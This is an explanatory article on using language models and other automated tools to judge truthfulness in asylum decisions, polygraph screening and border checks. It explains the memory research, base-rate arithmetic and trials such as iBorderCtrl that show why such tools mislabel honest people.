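# Language models and the judgment of truthfulness in asylum, policing, insurance, hiring and the courts

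## What a credibility assessment is and how a machine takes part in one

A credibility assessment is the decision whether to accept a person's account as true when making a legal or administrative ruling. Asylum officials make such decisions every day, as do police officers assessing crime reports, insurers assessing claims and judges hearing witnesses. Deception detection is the narrower task of classifying a statement or speaker as truthful or lying. The two differ because an honest person can be mistaken, and an official may reject a muddled account without supposing that anyone lied. Inventors have offered machines for detecting deception since the polygraph appeared in the 1920s. In the last few years, officials and companies have also begun to use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can classify, compare, summarise and generate text, to analyse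 what people tell them.

An asylum ruling can depend on one person's word because the fear behind the claim is hard to prove. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Herlihy and Turner observe in *Untested assumptions* (2015) that states that torture people do not generally publish the fact. People who flee rarely carry documents that confirm what happened to them, and there is usually no witness. The official must decide whether to believe the applicant's account in light of some general knowledge of the country.

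Much rides on that belief. Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie (2025), in *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections*, examined 120 refusals that Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board issued in 2019. In nearly three quarters of them the adjudicator had concluded that the claimant invented some or all of the story in order to deceive. (The article's text counts 87 such decisions and its tables 89; its detailed percentages rest on 89.)

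### What officials look for

Guidance gives officials a short list of indicators for testing an account. The Irish Legal Aid Board's *The Credibility Indicators* (2017) is a typical example. The account should be internally consistent, meaning that the applicant's statements agree with one another, within an interview and between the interview and the written forms. It should also agree with outside evidence, such as country reports and what family members or witnesses have told the authorities. It should be plausible, and it should contain enough detail, given what a person of that age, education and background would plausibly have noticed and remembered.

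Plausibility is the loosest of these, because the official has to imagine how people behave in places and dangers that may be unfamiliar. Herlihy and Turner describe a British ruling in which the judge doubted a man's account because he had sent his wife abroad before his sister, who had been raped. The judge evidently assumed that a truthful man would have sent his sister first.

Refugee law makes some allowance for the shortage of proof. The applicant must first substantiate the claim. The burden then passes to the state, which must "dispel any doubts" under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, as *Technology-related Risks to the Right to Asylum* (Westerling 2022) explains. The UN refugee agency's handbook also allows officials to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. An official who has checked the available evidence may accept statements that nobody can prove if they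 are coherent, plausible and consistent with generally known facts, and if the applicant is generally credible. That last condition weakens the rule considerably, because an applicant disbelieved on one point may lose the benefit of the doubt on every other. Evans Cameron and colleagues found that 43 of the 89 Canadian decisions contained reasoning that depends on the idea that someone who lies in one place lies elsewhere. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, however, regards disbelieving a truthful claimant as a worse mistake than believing a liar.

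Demeanour, or how a person looks and sounds while speaking, is not among the five Irish indicators, and experiments give good reason to leave it out. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies in which volunteers judged whether strangers were lying. Judges who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed also looked less honest on silent video, whether or not they were lying. Observers judged 47% of them truthful, compared with 54% of speakers with little at stake. Few people have a stronger motive to be believed than an asylum applicant. Trauma can also make applicants look dishonest, because the behaviour that people expect of liars overlaps with the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Even so, assumptions about demeanour lay behind 33 of the 89 Canadian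 findings of deception.

### Why a changed story is weak evidence of lying

Decision-makers rely on inconsistency far more than on demeanour. It appeared in 78 of the 89 Canadian decisions, most often as a conflict between two of the claimant's own statements. Three refugee lawyers on the research team then assessed how well each finding would stand up in court if only one kind of reasoning supported it. They judged that inconsistency alone would arguably have been enough in 32 of the 78. In a survey that Herlihy and Turner cite, Swedish migration officials said their most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions.

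A contradiction is evidence of a lie only to the extent that liars contradict themselves more than truthful people do. In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) set out to measure how often truthful people contradict themselves. They interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees who had come to Britain under group programmes. None had needed to tell a story to get protection or had anything to gain by inventing one. Each described one traumatic and one ordinary event, answered 15 set questions about each, and answered the same questions again three to 32 weeks later.

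All 39 refugees changed something in their accounts between interviews. For every hundred details in the first interview, there were on average 32 discrepancies in the second, counting new details. (One man's "we were slapped around" became "we were badly beaten".) People changed details they rated as peripheral more often than those they rated as central. This is a problem because interviewers tend to probe peripheral details for signs of real experience. Among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, discrepancies rose steeply with the delay between interviews, with a correlation of 0.70. Delay made no such difference among the others. Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted this interaction and warn that it may be a chance result. If it holds, long delays in the asylum system lead to more contradictions in the accounts of the people it has most reason to protect.

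A newer study with a larger sample supports the same conclusion. El-Jamal, Al Barathie and Karam (2026), in *Inconsistency in trauma reporting*, asked staff of a Beirut hospital twice, roughly two years apart, which traumas on a checklist they had experienced before the 2020 port explosion. The list included events such as a major accident or the death of a loved one. About 72% reported a different number of traumas the second time, split almost evenly between more and fewer. This figure probably understates the change, since someone who dropped one trauma and added another would count as consistent.

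Repeated events can be hard to tell apart in memory. A person whom soldiers detained six times may remember clearly what detention was like but have trouble remembering which beating happened in which month. Several of the refugees in the British study had this trouble, and may have described a different but similar event at the second interview. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* includes clinicians' reports of a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who compressed separate episodes from several years into what sounded like a few months. Listeners find an account of one instance of a repeated event less credible than an account of an event that happened only once, according to research cited in *Similarity is associated with where repeated-event memories fall on the semantic–episodic continuum*.

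When an applicant speaks through an interpreter, the file usually records the interpreter's wording. Two interpreters on different days may choose different words for the same kinship term, rank or kind of blow. Anyone who later compares the transcripts, by eye or with software, is therefore comparing the interpreters' choices as well as the applicant's memory.

The Canadian adjudicators mostly reasoned as if none of this were true. Of the 89 decisions, 66 relied on assumptions about consistency and 77 on assumptions about what claimants know or understand. In 60, the reasoning depended on people being able to explain their own memory, motives and behaviour. For example, an adjudicator might ask why the claimant told one officer of three weeks in detention and now speaks of four. Canadian courts require this as a matter of fairness, so that claimants have a chance to answer serious doubts.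 But "I must have been confused" will satisfy only an adjudicator who accepts that people have poor access to their own past thinking, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people give sincere but false explanations of their own choices. These counts come from written reasons, which may differ from what actually persuaded the adjudicator. They also cover only refusals, so they cannot show how often adjudicators overlooked the same contradictions in claims they accepted.

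Consistency may still be useful evidence of truthfulness. The British study included no group of liars, so it could not test whether false accounts change more than true ones. Herlihy and Turner accept that some applicants try to deceive, and they leave open whether an outright reversal should count for more than a detail remembered late. But the memory research does show that a change in someone's story is not enough to conclude that the story is false.

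### How well people tell lies from truth

The case for using a machine starts from how poorly people judge truthfulness. Bond and DePaulo, drawing on 206 documents and 24,483 judges, found that people without special aids or training classified 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. The gap reflects truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are.

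In 19 studies, police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other supposed experts assessed the same statements as lay people, and the two groups' accuracy was indistinguishable. Across the wider literature, the experts were somewhat more suspicious, and research on police work suggests that they are also more confident.

These percentages come from volunteers who had to judge a stranger on the spot, with no file, no country reports and no chance to ask a neighbour, so they are not the error rates of asylum officials. Outside the laboratory, people who discover a lie usually do so days or months later, through physical evidence or information from a third party. An official with a file can check some of this evidence. Whether officials do better than 54% is unknown, because measuring their accuracy requires ground truth (independent knowledge of whether each statement was true), which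 asylum files rarely contain.

What a machine could add depends partly on why people do so badly. They may rely on the wrong cues, and if that is the whole problem, software with better cues could outdo any official. But liars may also give off few useful cues, which would leave software with little to find either. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a meta-analysis that tested both explanations, found that people closely associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), which a frightened applicant with little schooling can easily give. Bond and DePaulo lean towards the second explanation, at least for snap judgments, and conclude that many lies are undetectable to an unaided listener. In one of their results, which favours software that works from text, judges who had only a written transcript did better than those who had only silent video, and not significantly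 worse than those who could watch and listen.

### Four jobs for a machine

A machine can give a verdict, either as a label, "truthful" or "deceptive", or as a probability that one of them applies. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had a language model give verdicts across 12 studies. The model, gemini-1.5-flash, is now old, and its best accuracy was 57.7%.

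A machine can flag a file. The software and the score may be the same as in its other uses, but a flag leads someone to look harder, call the person back or open an investigation. Whether a mistaken flag harms an honest claimant then depends on how open-minded the reviewer is.

A machine can also check a story against other data. Westerling discusses voice biometrics and digital forensics, such as the analysis of a phone's contents, which officials can compare with what an applicant has told them about origin or route. A mismatch does not prove a lie, since phones change hands and families move. Westerling worries that officials trust digital data too much, so that applicants must in practice disprove the machine's result, which raises the burden of proof that refugee law deliberately keeps low. The argument is theoretical, and Westerling does not measure how often this happens.

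The machine's least conspicuous job is summarising. It condenses an interview transcript into a few paragraphs for the official who will decide, as a British Home Office tool does, and gives no opinion on truthfulness. The summary can still sway the decision through what it omits and how it words the rest. In a 2025 essay, Roshan Melwani, who has worked at a human rights law firm, gives hypothetical examples in which "fled" becomes "left" or "enslaved" becomes "imprisoned". These paraphrases are defensible, but they make the claim slightly weaker.

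European data-protection law largely rules out fully automated asylum decisions, so a machine usually advises or prepares the material and a person makes the formal decision.

### How software gets from a text to a label

Two kinds of software can produce a verdict or a flag from text, and they go wrong in different ways.

A trained classifier is a model that developers fit to examples already labelled true or false, perhaps several hundred statements that investigators later confirmed or disproved. The developers first convert each statement into numbers. In a simple system, these numbers record the statement's length and how often certain words, negations or dates occur. The program gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at first, and the program adjusts them repeatedly until the false statements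 score as high, and the true ones as low, as it can make them. Developers should then test the program on labelled statements that were not used in the fitting, because a program with enough weights can match its own examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. In use, the program scores each new statement and labels it "deceptive" if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also causes more honest people to be labelled deceptive.

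This procedure fits the weights to any consistent difference between the two sets of examples, whether or not it has to do with lying. That includes the habits of the officers who typed them up. In asylum, the labels are a bigger problem. A developer who doesn't know which claims were false would be tempted to use past decisions as labels and count refused claims as false. A classifier trained on the Canadian refusals would then reproduce the adjudicators' assumptions about memory, and it would score well on any test that used the same kind of label.

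A prompted model is a general language model that is asked for a judgment without extra training for the task. The user writes an instruction, such as to decide whether a statement is truthful or deceptive and answer in one word, and adds the transcript. The software splits this text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then change each token's numbers according to the tokens around it. The model uses the results to calculate a probability for every possible next token. If "deceptive" is more probable than "truthful", it will usually be the answer. Many current models first generate a passage of reasoning, which is added to the text used to calculate the answer.

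This approach is appealing because it needs no labelled lies. But the model's probabilities come from an enormous body of writing and from later tuning, and people have written a great deal about how liars behave, much of it wrong. Rewording the instruction can also change the answer. The model will give well-written reasons on request, but these are also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the label.

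### What a flag is worth

Whatever produces the label, its usefulness depends on a figure that has nothing to do with the software. The base rate is the share of statements in a given setting that are in fact lies. A false positive is a truthful person or statement labelled deceptive. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those labelled deceptive who really are. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of liars whom the tool flags and *t* the share of truthful people whom it clears, then

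PPV = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*))

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claimants lie, and that a tool is right 74% of the time for both liars and truthful people. It flags 74 of the 100 liars, but also 26% of the 900 truthful claimants, which is 234 people. Of the 308 people flagged, only 74 lied, so the tool's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that are correct, is 24%. About three in four of the people flagged told the truth, even though the tool is 74% accurate. Judging every claimant truthful would be correct 90% of the time.

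The flags carry information. A flagged claimant in this example is more than twice as likely to be lying as a claimant picked at random, and only 26 of the 692 claimants whom the tool clears are liars. This could help an office decide which files to examine further, but treating a flag as a verdict would be disastrous. A human judge who performed at Bond and DePaulo's averages would accuse 47 of the liars and 351 of the truthful claimants, for a PPV of about 12%.

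The same tool's PPV rises to 74% if the base rate is 50%, and falls to about 5% if the base rate is 2%. Nobody knows which base rate is closest to the truth for asylum claims. Refusal rates cannot show this, because officials refuse some honest claims on legal grounds and others because they wrongly disbelieve them.

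## The polygraph and the Pentagon's plan to add AI to it

Nobody knows how many asylum applicants lie, but the share of US government employees who spy for another country is almost certainly tiny, which makes them very hard to find by testing everyone. US security agencies have used the polygraph to try to find them for decades, and the Pentagon now wants to improve it with AI. Its plans centre on cameras and automated scoring, but its researchers have also worked on software that analyses what people say and write.

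### How an examiner reaches a verdict

A polygraph uses sensors to record breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin, which increases with sweating. The examinee answers yes-or-no questions during the recording. None of these signals measures lying. Examiners believe the signals change more when a person lies, and they look for such changes on a chart, according to *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advised the government on behalf of the US National Academies. Some people react strongly to every question, so the examiner compares each person's reactions to different questions.

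The comparison-question test, which agencies use in both criminal investigations and staff screening, mixes two kinds of question. Relevant questions are about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Comparison questions are about common misdeeds that most people would rather not admit, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" In theory, a guilty person is more uneasy about the relevant questions, while an innocent person is more uneasy about the comparison questions because their denials are probably lies. The examiner treats a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of deception, and an equal or weaker one as a sign of truthfulness.

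This works only if the examinee worries about the right things, and the examiner tries to arrange that in an interview before the test. The examiner goes over the questions, chooses the comparison questions and may try to convince the examinee that the machine will catch any lie. Often the examiner asks the person to lie about something trivial and then shows that the machine detected it, sometimes by using a trick. The chart therefore depends partly on the interview, and a hostile examiner may get different reactions from a friendly one.

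A verdict of deception assumes that lying about the relevant question causes a state of mind that the comparison questions do not cause. It also assumes that this state changes the body in ways that the sensors record and the scoring picks out, and that nothing else causes the same changes. The last assumption is false, because the polygraph also registers stress, fear, anger and excitement in people who are telling the truth. An honest employee who knows that a bad result on the espionage question could end their career has good reason to react more strongly to it than to a question about stolen stationery. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may also react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty.

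George Maschke had held a security clearance for more than 11 years when he applied to join the FBI in 1994. According to his account in Ars Technica's *Polygraphs have major flaws. Are there better options?* (2026), he told the truth in his polygraph test the following spring and failed it. An outsider cannot check either his account or the examiner's verdict.

According to one theory, lying has a distinctive effect on the body because the liar's habit of answering honestly conflicts with the motive to deny. But the National Research Council points out that experimenters have recorded similar reactions in people who gave no answer. An honest person who expects a false accusation may also feel in conflict with the examiner.

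A different design, the concealed-information test, avoids part of the problem. An examiner might ask a burglary suspect whether the burglar got in by the front door, the kitchen door or the bathroom window. Someone who knows nothing about the burglary has no reason to keep reacting most strongly to the correct answer over a series of such questions. But the examiner has to know the correct answers, so this test cannot reveal whether an employee has committed an act of espionage that the examiner doesn't already know about.

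### The test of 10,000 employees

The Council's committee had to assess the polygraph for screening, when there is no particular incident to investigate, and found very little research on it. The 57 studies behind its accuracy estimates all concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. The committee concluded that in such tests examiners can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought the accuracy figures behind this conclusion were too high, because volunteers in a mock crime risk little by lying, and because in field studies some examiners already knew the evidence in the case and researchers often had no independent way to know who had lied.

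Screening is almost certainly less accurate, because its questions can be vague. Two employees who committed the same minor infraction may interpret a question like "Have you ever revealed classified information?" differently and react differently.

The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is higher than the research gives reason to expect. If examiners set the threshold to catch most of the spies, 8 of the 10 fail the test, but so do 1,598 innocent employees. Investigators then have about 200 people to look into for every spy among them. If examiners instead set the threshold to protect innocent employees, only 39 of those employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5% of all employees correctly.

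Actual screening programmes resembled the second case. The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported that very few people failed. The National Research Council concluded that such programmes must miss most deceptive examinees, even if none of them tries to beat the test. A trained spy may well try, since people can deliberately alter every signal the polygraph records.

The committee concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It noted that when doctors screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, those tests are either far more accurate than the polygraph or can be followed by a better test, and the polygraph has no such follow-up. The committee advised that if agencies kept using the polygraph, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and should not be the basis for a personnel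 decision.

The Energy Department, whose laboratories were the committee's main example, stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and employees in October 2006 unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007). The Defense Department expanded its polygraph testing.

### Why agencies kept the test

The Defense Department ran 43,434 polygraph examinations in one year (2010–11), mostly to screen applicants and employees. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) took this figure from an internal study and calculated that testing had more than doubled in a decade. The department seldom publishes such counts. *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2026 that the federal government as a whole runs tens of thousands of screening tests a year, according to a summary of the article in *Media Monitor*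 (2026).

The internal study also gives the main argument for the test, which is that people confess. When the chart shows a strong reaction to a relevant question, the examiner says there seems to be a problem with that topic and asks for an explanation, and many people then disclose something. The tests of 2010–11 produced 3,903 admissions of misconduct, about nine per hundred examinations, and the department maintained that most of this information would otherwise have stayed unknown. The total cannot show how many people lied and passed, or how many real threats the tests uncovered, because it includes minor security infractions as well as serious crimes.

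Confessions are evidence that a polygraph test puts pressure on people, which it could do without detecting lies. Mauriello, an expert interviewed by Michigan Public (2025), said that polygraphs are most effective at getting people to confess, not at detecting lies. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. In a 2008 report on detecting deception, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, remarked that a cardboard box covered in foil would be cheaper than a voice stress analyser and could still make people believe that a lie detector was at work (quoted in Aftergood, 2021, *Quest for Truth*).

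Deterrence depends on the same belief. The Council's committee thought that screening probably discourages some people who would be security risks from applying and some employees from breaking rules. But the committee was more worried that security officials would trust the test too, and relax other precautions because employees had passed.

A false alarm on the polygraph can also prompt confessions that seem to justify it. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) describes agencies halting clearances after applicants reacted strongly to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, although nobody had documented any disqualifying behaviour. When told of an anomaly on the chart, some applicants volunteered minor matters, such as drug use decades earlier, that did not disqualify them but made them look less trustworthy.

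Security agencies still use the polygraph, although Congress has barred most private employers from using it since 1988 and courts rarely admit its results. A speaker in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026) called it "the only tool that we've got" and said AI would eventually create a better one.

### Contactless sensors and eye tracking

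The Pentagon has been looking beyond the polygraph for about two decades. Aftergood (2007), in *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program*, reported that a directive had introduced "credibility assessment" as a name for existing or future techniques that assess truthfulness from physical reactions and behaviour. In the Pentagon's usage, the term means detecting deception, not deciding whether to accept someone's account. In a 2008 report, JASON reviewed several candidates, including radar, thermal imaging and eye tracking. It judged none of them mature and found no compelling evidence for monitoring people's bodies remotely in real operations.

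The Defense Innovation Unit, which seeks out commercial technology for the Pentagon, later asked companies to automate the work under the name Polygraph+. DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* reports that the unit wanted cameras or other contactless sensors to record signals such as heart rate, breathing and pupil size. Software would combine the signals into a score, a job that trained evaluators did by hand, and a dashboard would show the result in real time to the people making the assessment. The unit was also interested in natural language processing, software that analyses speech or text, which could allow the assessment to include an examinee's words as well as physical signals.

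The unit asked companies to validate their sensors against the measures already in use. Such a comparison can show that a camera reads a pulse as well as an attached sensor does, but not that the pulse reveals a lie. The unit also wanted the complete system to outperform current methods. That would be hard to show for screening unless record-keeping had improved since 2003, when the Council found that federal agencies did not collect data in a form that allowed anyone to measure their tests' accuracy.

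*Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the unit picked two companies in 2023 to build prototypes. Presage Technologies says it needs only ordinary cameras to measure a person's pulse and breathing. Altec Research's prototype tracks head movement and the face's skin temperature and pore activity.

Meanwhile the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government, was studying EyeDetect, a commercial system from the Utah company Converus. Examinees answer questions on a screen while infrared cameras record their eye movements and pupil dilation. The software converts these measurements into a "credibility score". Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces the research through budget documents. By 2022 the Defense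 Intelligence Agency was testing the technique on personnel in specialised training, with mixed results. The researchers then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to develop a government-owned algorithm for judging credibility. Congress added $3 million for fiscal 2023. The following year Texas A&M University ran field trials under a University of Maryland laboratory. The trials used a different population from Oak Ridge's, and the questions covered issues relevant to the Texas–Mexico border.

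There was good reason to try the system on new people. The Intercept (2023) quotes a member of Converus's own advisory board as saying in 2020 that the database was still relatively small and came mostly from one laboratory. He said he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until others had replicated the results.

DCSA's budget papers for fiscal 2026 mention further collection of EyeDetect data but list no new money for the project. Biometric Update takes this as a sign that the research is moving into a larger system for monitoring cleared staff, though it could equally mean that the project is winding down. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for security clearances, and as of 2025 it had issued no directive authorising agencies to use eye-movement scores as evidence in clearance decisions.

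### The $30.3 million request and the declassified slides

In September 2026 news organisations reported that DCSA was asking for $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. According to Stanciuc, the agency wants $6.42 million in 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million in each of the next four years. Congress had not yet approved the request. The money would pay for "standoff sensing" (taking physical readings without attaching a device to the person) and for machine-learning software to score the results and help evaluators decide. DCSA would use the tools to vet staff and to look for insiders who might pose a threat.

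The request became public during an investigation into leaks about the Iran war and other matters. Investigators had given polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, which cited *The New York Times*. There is some evidence for polygraph tests about specific incidents, and questions about a known leak are at least closer to those tests than general screening is.

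Besides considering sensors, the Pentagon had, as of July, been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). The article drew on declassified presentation slides and earlier official statements. According to the slides, researchers had been developing models to scan spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech".

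DCSA replied to questions about this on 30 September. It said its "active research and development" on modernising the polygraph did not involve generative AI, large language models, vocal analysis, the coding of facial movements or the analysis of micro-expressions (brief, involuntary facial expressions). It said it would continue to monitor these technologies in case they became useful later.

DCSA did not address the models for "deceptive speech" in its reply, and they could fall outside every item on its list. A classifier trained to score the words in a transcript generates no content, need not be a large language model and does not analyse the sound of a voice. DCSA also limited its statement to active research in one programme. It is therefore unclear whether the Pentagon has dropped the work on deceptive speech, paused it or moved it elsewhere.

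### Whether AI would compound the errors

National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told *Defense News* that software for reading speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions has no scientific backing and will compound existing errors. Experts interviewed by *MIT Technology Review* also thought that AI would add uncertainty to a weak test. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University in Rotterdam told the magazine that there is "still no Pinocchio's nose", and that people who know how a lie detector works can beat it. In 2003, the Council said that computers could in theory use more of the polygraph chart than human scorers do, but that nobody had shown they were more accurate, and that combining the polygraph with other data might multiply the difficulties.

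Whether errors compound depends on how an agency combines the results. Suppose everyone in the Council's imaginary workforce takes a second test with the same error rates as the more sensitive polygraph, and the errors of the two tests are unrelated. If investigators pursue anyone who fails either test, they will probably catch nine or ten of the 10 spies, but the number of innocent people under suspicion will rise from 1,598 to about 2,940. If they pursue only those who fail both, that number will instead fall from 1,598 to about 256, but they will probably miss three or four spies.

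So a second weak test can help. The Council accepted this in principle, but found no serious research on such combinations. The benefit shrinks if the tests make the same mistakes. Pupils, skin and pulse may all react to the same fear, and then both tests will tend to flag the same frightened, honest people. Agreement between the two results will then make investigators more confident without making them much more accurate.

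A machine-learning classifier trained on polygraph records in which lies are identified by confessions would mostly find the kind of liar the polygraph already catches. Examinees often confess because an examiner has challenged them about a strong reaction on the chart. Liars who stayed calm and passed would remain in the records as truthful people.

Marion Oswald, a law professor, told *MIT Technology Review* that she fears agencies will use new forms of lie detection more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool. Such a prop may still produce confessions, as the polygraph does, and it might produce more if people believe it contains advanced AI.

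The Pentagon gives mostly practical reasons for continuing. It has a backlog of security clearances, the current method requires a lot of manual work from trained evaluators, and the Defense Innovation Unit hoped automation would reduce human error and bias. Automated scoring has one clear advantage in that it can apply the same rules to every chart, whatever the examiner expects to find. But the examiner would still influence the interview, which helps shape the chart.

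DCSA says it studied eye tracking because Congress required it to, that it evaluates new technologies with "rigorous, scientific practices" and that it will give the results to decision-makers. The Council also favoured more research into detecting security threats, but it wanted a substantial part of that research to be run by organisations with no operational responsibility for detecting deception and no commitment to a particular technique. Oak Ridge and the two universities have done some of the work on EyeDetect, but DCSA, which would use the new polygraph, is also asking for the money to develop it.

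## Automated interviews at borders: iBorderCtrl and AVATAR

A polygraph test takes between an hour and a half and four hours, which is too long for a border queue. Researchers in Europe and the United States have tried to build faster systems in which an animated official on a screen asks the questions and software looks for signs of lying. The European project was iBorderCtrl, short for Intelligent Portable Border Control System. It ran from September 2016 to August 2019, and the EU paid its entire cost of €4.5 million, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. Its 13 partners included several technology companies, police or border guards from Hungary, Poland and Latvia, and Manchester Metropolitan University, which supplied the lie detector. The American system, a kiosk called AVATAR, came from the University of Arizona.

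### From the webcam to the border guard

iBorderCtrl was meant to speed up land crossings for people from outside the EU by doing much of the checking before they arrived. Travellers registered at home, where they uploaded their passport and details of their trip. An animated border guard in a navy blue uniform then asked them questions, such as their surname and the purpose of the journey, while software analysed their faces through the webcam. At the end the system issued a QR code.

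At the border, a guard scanned the code with a handheld device, took fingerprints and checked the traveller's face against the passport. Another program combined the interview result with these checks to give a risk score. Low-risk travellers would have a short document check and the others a longer one. Keeley Crockett, one of the lie detector's developers, told Government Executive (2018) that it provides a risk score and does not make a fully automated decision.

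The developers also planned for the animated guard's attitude to change between questions, depending on how deceptive the software rated the traveller. An honest person who notices the guard becoming sceptical may well become more nervous. If nervousness raises the deception score, one wrong score could lead to several more.

### How Silent Talker scores a face

iBorderCtrl's lie detector was a version of Silent Talker, which researchers in Manchester had been developing since the early 2000s. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) traces the idea to Janet Rothwell, who had been a student in Leeds when a serial killer murdered a woman from the dormitory next door. Police had interviewed and released the killer nine times, and Rothwell wondered whether a computer could have alerted them. As a graduate student, she trained a neural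 network on a few dozen clips of people answering questions honestly and dishonestly. She later said that the network failed if the person wore glasses.

O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe the version built for iBorderCtrl. The software first finds the head and eyes in each frame of video. It then works out their state, for example whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. It tracks 38 such measurements over one second of video, and a neural network turns them into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The software discards any second in which it cannot find the face and both eyes. The score for an answer is the average over the *n* seconds that remain:

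D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The software labels the answer truthful if D is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it is +0.05 or higher, and unknown in between. Suppose an answer lasts four seconds, and the four seconds score 0.6, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. The average is 0.1, so the software labels the answer deceptive, although two of the four seconds scored as truthful. One usable second is enough to produce a label, and the score does not depend on the traveller's words.

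The developers accept that no single movement shows that someone is lying. They argue that combinations of many small movements might, and that a neural network can find these without a correct psychological theory of lying. "We let the AI figure it out," James O'Shea told MIT Technology Review. This could work in principle, but the patterns a trained classifier finds may have nothing to do with lying. Without a theory, the only reason to trust the software is its performance on people who were not in its training data.

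### The suitcase test

The published test of the iBorderCtrl version had 32 volunteers, though the paper's abstract gives 30. Fifteen told the truth. They packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered questions under their own names. The other 17 received a false identity, a short life story and an invented relative in the EU. They packed the same items, but an accomplice of the researchers then hid either seeds or soap powder standing in for drugs, or a test tube of pretend infectious material, in a perfume box. All the volunteers saw a still picture of a border guard and heard 13 questions in a synthetic voice, including "What is in your case?" A hidden operator clicked from one question to the next.

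The software was about 96% accurate when footage of the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. That figure means little because each volunteer either only lied or only told the truth, so a program that had learned to recognise individuals could have scored just as well. In a harder test, the researchers trained the software on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one liar and one truthful person. They repeated this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. On average, the software was right 73.66% of the time for liars and 75.55% for truthful people. Newspapers reported these results as 75% or 76% accuracy.

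Accuracy varied widely around those averages. The software was 100% accurate for five of the nine liars but 10% accurate for another. It was right half the time or less for three of the nine truthful people. If each group is treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for average accuracy is about 47% to 100% for liars and about 57% to 94% for truthful people. The results are therefore consistent with the software doing no better than guessing on liars it hasn't seen.

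The sample was also unbalanced. Seven of the 10 women lied, compared with 10 of the 22 men, so the software could have learned to treat a woman's face as a sign of deception. Only 10 volunteers were of Asian or Arabic background, and none were black. The developers acknowledged that the imbalance might have affected the results and that they had too little training data.

Even in a larger and more balanced sample, the volunteers would have had little at stake, which is also a weakness of the mock crimes in polygraph research. Maja Pantic of Imperial College London pointed out, in a comment reported by Gizmodo, that people who lie on a researcher's instructions behave differently from people who could go to jail if caught. Truthful volunteers also had nothing to fear, whereas an honest traveller may dread being turned away.

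Even if the averages held at a real border, most of the people flagged would be honest. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 travellers lie. The software would flag about 74 of them, along with about 2,420 of the 9,900 who told the truth, so only about 3% of the people flagged would be lying. Project staff hoped to reach 85% accuracy with more testing, according to Fortune (2018). At that level the software would still flag 1,485 honest travellers along with 85 liars, and those honest travellers would need the longer check that the system was supposed to spare them.

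### Four false answers at the Hungarian border

In January 2019, *AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019) announced six months of trials at four land crossings in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how a reporter tried the system that year before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software marked four answers as false and scored her 48 out of 100. A Hungarian policeman told her the system recommended further checks, though nobody carried them out. Travellers did not usually see their results, and she got hers only by filing a request under European privacy law.

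One traveller's experience cannot establish an error rate, but misjudging four of 16 honest answers is about average for software that was right about three quarters of the time on truthful people, as in the suitcase test.

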